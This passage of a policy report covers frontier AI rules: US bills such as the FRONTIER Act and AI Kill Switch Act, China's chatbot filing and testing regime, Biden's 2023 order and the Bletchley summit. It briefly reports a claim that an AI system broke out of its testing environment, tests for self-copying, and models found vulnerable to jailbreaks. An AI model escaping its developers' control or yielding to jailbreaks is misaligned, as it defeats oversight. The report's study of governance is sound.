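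The Senate removed the ban on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas and then abandoned it. After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted for removal, so the count overstates the opposition to overriding state laws. The vote still mattered for frontier models because a ban like the one the House had passed would have made SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, largely unenforceable.

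On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had passed no statute on frontier models. The order criticized Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name but did not mention SB 53. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week, SB 53 took effect on schedule, and Illinois approved its law within months.

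The White House then asked Congress for a national law that would override state AI laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* summarizes the White House's March 2026 proposal. Under it, states could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children, but they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

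### The federal bills of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley brought back the idea of testing models before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make the largest developers submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. A year later, Hawley welcomed the administration's informal testing but wanted "a little more process around it".

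In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It ranged from rules for frontier models to workforce training and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt at a federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted Congress to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

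On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill limited to frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported it, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week (quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Much of the bill resembles SB 53, including the published safety framework and the transparency report by the time of release. It would add three layers of enforcement, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

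1. An outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework.
2. The very largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If that organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.
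3. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding.

The weighing of benefits against risks is close to the test Marcus proposed in 2023. But his FDA-style review would have come before every major release, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let companies release models unless the Secretary intervened. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

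The bill would also limit the government by making the Secretary's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This was topical because the administration had used export controls in June to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Officials could presumably still restrict models for other reasons.

One weakness of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that it would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous models could fall outside the law. The act would also be slow to take effect, because large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks.

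Two other House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It revives the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, which the newer state laws had dropped. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* puts the penalty for defying a shutdown order at up to $20 million a day.

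| Bill | Introduced | Power over a model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Developers must submit a model for government testing before release |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model for a limited time |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a shutdown |

All three bills go beyond SB 53 because they would let the federal government keep a model from the public or withdraw it. None has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committees during the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

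Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support to pass that month. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and that the United States would lose its lead over China if AI development halted. Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Democrats disagreed about overriding state laws. Trahan defended her bill as a way to put AI safety "out in the open", under the Commerce Department, and the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited her work approvingly. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

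By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch, Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, which covers some AI-made images, but no law that puts duties on the developers of frontier models. Blumenthal told the May 2023 hearing that the Kids Online Safety Act was his attempt to make up for Congress's failure on social media. Neither that bill nor any of his proposals on frontier models had become law three and a half years later.

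### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. They expect the states to keep making their own rules but think the new Congress could pass a federal standard and supervise the industry more closely. Investors evidently took the result seriously, since technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the following days.

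If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act and the other bills before January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them then. A Democratic majority may be less willing than a Republican one to override state laws, which is what the White House most wants from a national standard. Trump can also veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

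## China's registration rule for chatbots

Five weeks before the Senate questioned Altman about licensing, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published a draft rule requiring a security assessment before a chatbot could open to the public. The final rule took effect on 15 August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. Italy had already stopped one product for a month, but China's rule was the first to require state clearance for every new public chatbot. It came nearly three years before the United States first forced released models offline.

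### From draft to final rule

The CAC issued the draft on 11 April 2023, and it and six other agencies adopted a milder version on 10 July. The table compares the draft (DigiChina, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, 2023) with the final text (Chinese central government, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

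| Subject | Draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Submit it before serving the public | Carry it out, with no time stated |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the model, with no deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | None beyond those in other laws |

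Both versions require output to respect "core socialist values". A chatbot may not, for example, encourage people to overthrow the socialist system or break up the country.

The final rule also exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under this rule.

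### The filing procedure

The duty to file covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Interim Measures do not define. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the phrase covers every AI service open to the public, including image generators and services built on foreign models. Offering a model through an API also counts.

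Much of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The usual steps are:

1. The company files its algorithm on a CAC website, naming a responsible person and attaching a self-assessment. This is largely a formality.
2. For a public chatbot, it then prepares a harder filing, which lawyers call the large-model filing. This includes a security report, the user agreement, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
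3. The company tests the model itself or hires someone to do it.
4. It opens test accounts for the authorities, who question the model before release. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. The CAC's provincial office passes the filing up to the national office, which issues a number and publishes it.

An app that simply calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a shorter registration with the local office, according to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

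The lawyers disagreed on some details, such as whether provincial officials run tests themselves or just forward documents. They also told Bit Wise that the procedure kept changing, so one company's experience was a poor guide to the next one's.

### The tests

The current tests are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, of which eight concern core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and bad answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

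| Test | Questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe output | At least 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5 percent |

The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether. Its questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model has to discuss them acceptably.

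The standard also regulates training data. A company must sample each source and reject any source where more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

A chatbot must pass both these tests and the authorities' own, as ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains. Nobody has published what the official tests contain. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other content to be the main concern.

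The first chatbots were registered before these requirements were written down. A draft appeared in October 2023, and the final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), followed in February 2024. In the meantime, an employee handling one company's filing complained that regulators were still unclear about what they wanted, according to ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*.

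### Filing or approval?

The law calls the procedure *beian*, which means putting something on record. The Interim Measures refer to the filing procedure in a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days after its service starts. They don't expressly require a company to wait for permission.

Scholars disagree about whether the system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise, who quotes both, concludes that officials can and do keep public chatbots offline. Pi and colleagues call the system "pre-market approval", although they found no explicit legal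 basis for the rounds of testing.

Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better, while Zhang's still fits apps built on a model already on file. A company that launches without filing risks removal from app stores, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against its staff. For the dates in this report, the rule counts as prior approval.

### Ernie Bot

Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to invited users from a waiting list. It received approval on 30 August and opened the chatbot to everyone the next day, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023). The limited trial lasted 168 days.

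Approval clearly determined the final date. *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) lists eight companies and research institutes that opened models on 31 August, including ByteDance, SenseTime and Zhipu AI. All eight are very unlikely to have finished their products on the same day by chance.

It is harder to say when Baidu would have opened Ernie Bot without the rule. The Interim Measures were in force for only the last 16 days of the trial, but the draft had been public since the trial's fourth week, and ignoring it would have been a large risk. Ernie Bot may also have needed work, since its early rollout disappointed investors. But Fortune (2023) reported that by June Baidu was claiming Ernie beat the version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3.5. If Baidu was ready by then, the wait for approval delayed the opening by at least two months.

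For another rough comparison, Google opened Bard to a waiting list on 21 March 2023 and dropped the list in most countries 50 days later. If Ernie Bot's trial had been as short, the chatbot would have opened to the public in early May, nearly four months sooner than it did. So the rule probably accounts for two to four months of the gap, though both figures depend on guesses about Baidu's readiness.

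While Ernie Bot's release was delayed, Baidu built the chatbot's technology into its search engine and other products, which gave the public some access to it. When Ernie Bot opened to the public, it was heavily censored on some topics, according to DW's *China* (2023).

### Later releases

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed the lighter registration, according to the latest of the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notices, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services had been 190 in August 2024 and, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 at the end of 2025.

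The CAC does not publish failures, and they are not necessarily final, because a company that does not pass can adjust its model and try again. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, and about 45 percent had completed the filing. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, some of which may never have wanted to open their models to the public.

Information on waiting times is incomplete. A news report in late 2023 put the filing process at two to three months and described one employee who talked to regulators almost three times a week. In February 2026 officials in Beijing, where 216 models had completed the filing, said they had cut the average time to two months by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Beijing may well be quicker than other places because its officials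 have the most practice.

The delay probably affects a company's first chatbot most. The national standard calls for a new safety assessment after an important model update, but the company can do this in-house. DeepSeek first appeared in the algorithm register in June 2024, seven months before it released R1, and had only two entries as of November 2025.

Apple waited much longer. It launched Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024, but Chinese regulators didn't approve it until July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Apple reportedly planned to work with Baidu and Alibaba on the Chinese version, and it presumably spent some of those 20 months finding partners and adapting the product.

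### Models that anyone can download

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights so that others can run the models on their own computers. The Interim Measures do not mention this practice. They apply to services that generate content for the mainland public, and publishing weights is arguably not such a service, because someone else has to run the model before it generates anything. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) similarly describes the rule as focused on the public-facing end of the chain from basic model to finished app.

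On that reading, a developer can publish weights without waiting but must file before opening its own chatbot in China. Anyone else who runs the downloaded model as a public service must also file. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, says the full filing applies to models that a company fine-tunes or deploys independently. A model could therefore reach programmers around the world before ordinary Chinese users can chat with it. This is an inference from the text, though, and officials could still pressure a developer informally.

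### New rules in 2025 and 2026

China has added several rules without replacing the Interim Measures. Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to include language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

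*人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists further changes in July 2026. Rules for chatbots that imitate a human companion took effect, and seven AI services that run directly on phones completed their filings. The CAC also announced the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI, in which it had acted against more than 14,000 products.

A general AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023. According to the Chinese news outlet ifeng, China's economic planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed it up, then repeated the promise in November and also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The law had not passed by December, so the government was still clearing chatbots under rules it had labelled "interim" more than three years earlier.

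### China's earlier control of platforms

China had similar rules for websites long before it regulated chatbots. In September 2000, almost three years before MySpace launched, it began requiring commercial websites to obtain a licence and other sites to file with the authorities. Domestic social platforms therefore operated under state supervision from the start and had to censor their users' posts.

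The Chinese government blocked Twitter in June 2009, days before the twentieth anniversary of the killings around Tiananmen Square, and Facebook that July, after deadly ethnic riots in the city of Ürümqi. Facebook was then five years and five months old. The EU's first formal hold on part of a platform, TikTok Lite's rewards, came 15 years later. Article 20 of the Interim Measures similarly lets the CAC have foreign chatbots blocked if they break Chinese rules.

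The chatbot rule's main parts came from rules for platforms. The draft referred to a security assessment that China created in 2018 for online services that can influence public opinion. The algorithm register opened in 2022 for systems that recommend or rank posts. Before April 2023, about 85 percent of new entries were for personalized recommendations or for search and filtering, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

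China issued its rule on "deep synthesis", which covers machine-generated content, five days before ChatGPT launched, and the rule took effect on 10 January 2023. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) include text generation in the rule's scope and list algorithm filing among its duties. If those duties count as the first binding ones, China's interval after ChatGPT's launch shrinks from 258 days to 41.

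The American senators regretted their record on social media, but the Chinese government had no such failure to make up for. Like Italy, it used powers it already had, and it could act quickly because a regulator and a filing system were already in place. Zou and Zhang describe the Interim Measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content, so the rule is weak evidence of early concern about the dangers of frontier models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

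Bit Wise points out that the CAC could use its access to unreleased models to look for such dangers. Other Chinese bodies have begun to study them. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute published tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high-risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. The national standard that took effect the same month lists 31 risks but does not specifically include this one.

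## The Biden executive order of October 2023

On 21 July 2023, eleven days after China adopted its rule for public chatbots, President Biden brought seven AI companies to the White House to announce voluntary safety commitments. Just over three months later, he signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Neither step gave officials a say in when a company could release a model.

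### The July 2023 commitments

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises. One was to test AI systems before releasing them, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, develop ways of marking AI-generated content and publish what their systems could and could not do.

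The fact sheet does not specify how long the tests should last, what result would count as a failure or what a company should do after one. It includes no penalty, and the law firm Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) calls the commitments non-binding. The Associated Press, in a report reposted by Crooks and Liars (2023), noted that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In theory, the FTC could have treated a broken promise as deception, as it did with Facebook's privacy promises, but the promise to test would have been hard to break because it set no standard for the tests.

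The commitments also covered only generative models more powerful than the best then available, according to JD Supra, so they did not affect products already on the market. The leading developers were already testing their models. OpenAI, for example, had spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 334 days after ChatGPT's launch. Most of its 36 pages are instructions to federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies it as applying mainly to the government. A president needs authority from a statute to impose duties on companies. For frontier developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national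 defense.

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to demand regular reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. The term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The reports had to cover:

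- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of safety tests, and what the company had done in response

The order directed the government to write guidelines for those tests. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence people or events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not explicitly require companies to run such tests during that period.

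Nobody can know for certain what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used computing power as a temporary stand-in for capability until the Commerce Department chose a better measure.

| Subject of the report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins | More than 10^23 operations in training |
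| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The cluster rule showed the government who had the means to train a large model. A cluster at the threshold would need just under 12 days at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations. Real training uses only part of a cluster's capacity, so several weeks is more realistic.

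The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one because biological models are much smaller. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a paper from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers train AI models, reports that leading biological models had been trained with around 10^22 operations. It also found that a language model trained with 10^25 operations could take in all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still escape both thresholds, because biology would make up only a minority of its training data.

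The order set no minimum testing period and did not require developers to get approval before release. If a company had reported that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, section 4.2 would have let the Commerce Department ask further questions but not delay the launch. The penalties were also small for such large companies. Under the Defense Production Act, willfully refusing to report can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

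### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department sent the companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. That was nearly 14 months after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the first general federal duty on social platforms came more than 22 years after Facebook's. Using the survey's date slightly understates the delay for AI, because a company could not break the duty until the time to answer had run out.

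On 11 September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reporting (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify the department by email of any training run above 10^26 operations that it had conducted in the past quarter or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal left biological models for a separate survey.

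Suppose that the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and that a developer then planned a model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The model is therefore just over the threshold. If training runs from 1 August to 30 October and the company releases the model on 10 November, the main steps might be as follows. The dates of Commerce's questions are invented.

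| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The company reports the planned run, which falls within the next six months |
| 1 May | Commerce sends questions |
| 31 May | Answers are due on security and control of the weights |
| 15 July | The company reports the planned run again, which leads to another round of questions |
| 15 October | The company reports that the run is under way |
| 20 October | Commerce sends new questions, including on safety tests |
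| 10 November | The company releases the model |
| 19 November | Answers are due, including the test results |

Commerce would have known about the model almost seven months before its release, but the company could lawfully have sent the test results nine days after the release. If the answers were incomplete, Commerce could have demanded a corrected version within 14 days, but this would not have affected the release either. The company would have had to notify Commerce every quarter until it had reported seven quarters in a row without a large training run.

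The order's reporting system would have given officials earlier warning than California's SB 53 does. But Commerce would have kept companies' answers confidential, so the public would have learned nothing directly from them.

### Did any model cross the threshold?

Probably no general model released while the order was in force was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers often keep these figures secret, so Epoch AI estimates them from published details about the model, its hardware or its scores on standard tests.

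| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

The Llama figure is fairly certain because Meta published the model's size and the amount of training data. The other 2024 figures are rougher. Epoch AI's method of estimating from test scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI checked it against models with known figures. An underestimate that large would put Gemini Ultra slightly over the threshold. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's o1, which also came out in 2024. In its September 2024 proposal, Commerce similarly described the threshold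 as above "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters.

Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) places above 10^26 operations. It came out four weeks after the order was revoked, but xAI had finished the model's main training by early January. The order still applied then, so the company probably had to report the run.

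At least one biological model crossed the order's lower threshold for such models. On 25 June 2024 the startup EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model for designing proteins, according to Fortune (2024). Biohub's *ESM3* reports that training used more than 10^24 operations, ten times that threshold. EvolutionaryScale offered a small version for download and access to the model through an API, and the order did not require it to wait before doing so. Since Commerce keeps survey answers confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported the model.

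### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after 448 days in force. Commerce never issued a final version of the proposed reporting rule. A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) later that month, required officials to identify actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new administration's policy.

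The revocation left no federal duty aimed specifically at frontier developers. Trump could not have removed the reporting duty by himself if Congress had put it in a statute. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could still use it to demand similar reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's own Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, resemble those in Biden's order.

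### Too strong or too weak?

Republicans promised in their 2024 election platform to repeal the order because, they said, it held back innovation. Business groups made narrower complaints about the reporting rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that the government had not justified quarterly reports and should ask for them once a year. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds.

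The Commerce Department expected all the companies together to spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee, which looks like a light burden for some of the richest companies in the world. Annual reports would have saved some of that time, but a developer could have trained and released a model between reports. The objection to thresholds is stronger, because a fixed number misses a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Biden's order at least let Commerce lower the threshold, which the FRONTIER Act would not.

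The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of the rule, considered the information vital to ensuring that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. That is a good reason to collect the reports, but it does not cover what officials would have done if a report had shown a problem.

Others thought the order could not do enough. Schumer responded that the real answer had to come from legislation. Later events support his view, since the order's main duty for frontier developers applied to almost no released models and then ended when the presidency changed hands.

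The order may still have influenced companies in ways its text does not show. Some AI professionals told IAPP that its revocation would give companies permission to push back against safety efforts, which implies that the order had put some pressure on them. Others expected safety-minded companies to keep developing rules under the new administration. A Brookings Institution fellow pointed out that many of the order's broad aims resembled those of Trump's first-term orders on AI.

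### The effect on release dates

No developer is known to have postponed a model because of the commitments or the order. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all released major new models while the order was in force, and the order gave the Commerce Department no power to stop them.

The order could have delayed releases indirectly, since a company that expected officials to read its test results might have tested more carefully and released a little later. The commitments might have had the same effect, and the order also supported a new government testing body, the US AI Safety Institute. But the leading companies already tested their models before 2023, so a delay of a few weeks would be hard to distinguish from ordinary preparation.

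## The Bletchley summit and government testing before release

Britain opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order and eleven months after ChatGPT's public release. At the two-day summit, a group of governments and companies agreed in principle that officials should help test frontier models before release, something Western governments had never done with social platforms.

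### Who attended and what they agreed

Representatives of 28 countries and the EU attended the summit. The guests included Kamala Harris, the US vice president, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, and company leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. On the first day, all the governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) called a "world-first agreement".

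*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Such harm could occur if people misused a model or its developer failed to control it. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought the risks hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

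The declaration encourages developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but it imposes no obligations and leaves each country free to choose its own policies. That probably made it easier for the United States and China to sign the same text.

On the second day, a smaller group backed a separate statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the EU and ten countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan but not China. It also lists ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. They include all seven that had made voluntary commitments at the White House in July, as well as Mistral AI and xAI.

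The participants agreed that models should be tested before and after deployment for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside testing happened. In a press release, the UK government described this as a move away from leaving the judgment of a model's safety "solely with the companies".

But the statement set no deadline for companies to hand over a model, no length for the tests and no consequence for a bad result. The Financial Times, citing people close to the companies, reported in February 2024 that the companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of what British testers found.

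### Why platforms had no early summit

No comparable meeting followed so soon after the launch of a social platform. In May 2011, seven years after Facebook's launch, France invited Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives to a forum before a G8 summit, but the forum covered the internet in general and much of the talk was about economic growth. A closer parallel is the Christchurch Call of May 2019, when Facebook was 15 years old. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies promised to act against terrorist material online, two months after a gunman broadcast his attack on a New Zealand mosque live on Facebook.

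The companies' warnings help explain the difference. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met all three the week before, and he announced the summit in June. No social platform's founder gave governments a similar warning in the platform's first year. If the count starts at GPT-2 instead of ChatGPT, the summit took four years and eight months, still much less time than the Christchurch Call.

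### The British and American testing bodies

Britain had already started building a testing team. Its Frontier AI Taskforce had £100 million of public money and was 18 weeks old when its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, published a progress report just before the summit. *On the UK Summit* quotes him as expecting a few companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024, which would leave the government only months to prepare.

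At the summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Britain renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its first milestone was to have tests ready for the next generation of models. Ministers also commissioned a report on the science of AI risk from a group led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to a statement to the UK Parliament.

On the summit's first day, Harris announced an American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither CAISI nor the British institute can order a company to hand over a model or postpone a release.

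CAISI has always been small. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It has since taken a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Some critics feared that political pressure could alter or suppress the center's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

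### The first year of testing

In June 2023 Sunak said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that this had mostly not happened, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing a nice idea that was very hard to carry out. Meta's Nick Clegg objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country.

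It is less clear whether the companies had broken a promise. The Bletchley statement records that they recognised "the importance" of working with governments on tests, which is weaker than a commitment to give AISI any particular model. Sunak had presented the deal as firmer than its text. Clegg's complaint also had some merit, and Britain and the United States had already agreed on 1 April to develop tests together.

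AISI could still examine models that were already on sale. In May 2024 it published results for five unnamed language models, all of which were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to:

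- publish a safety framework before the next summit
- set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable
- refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds
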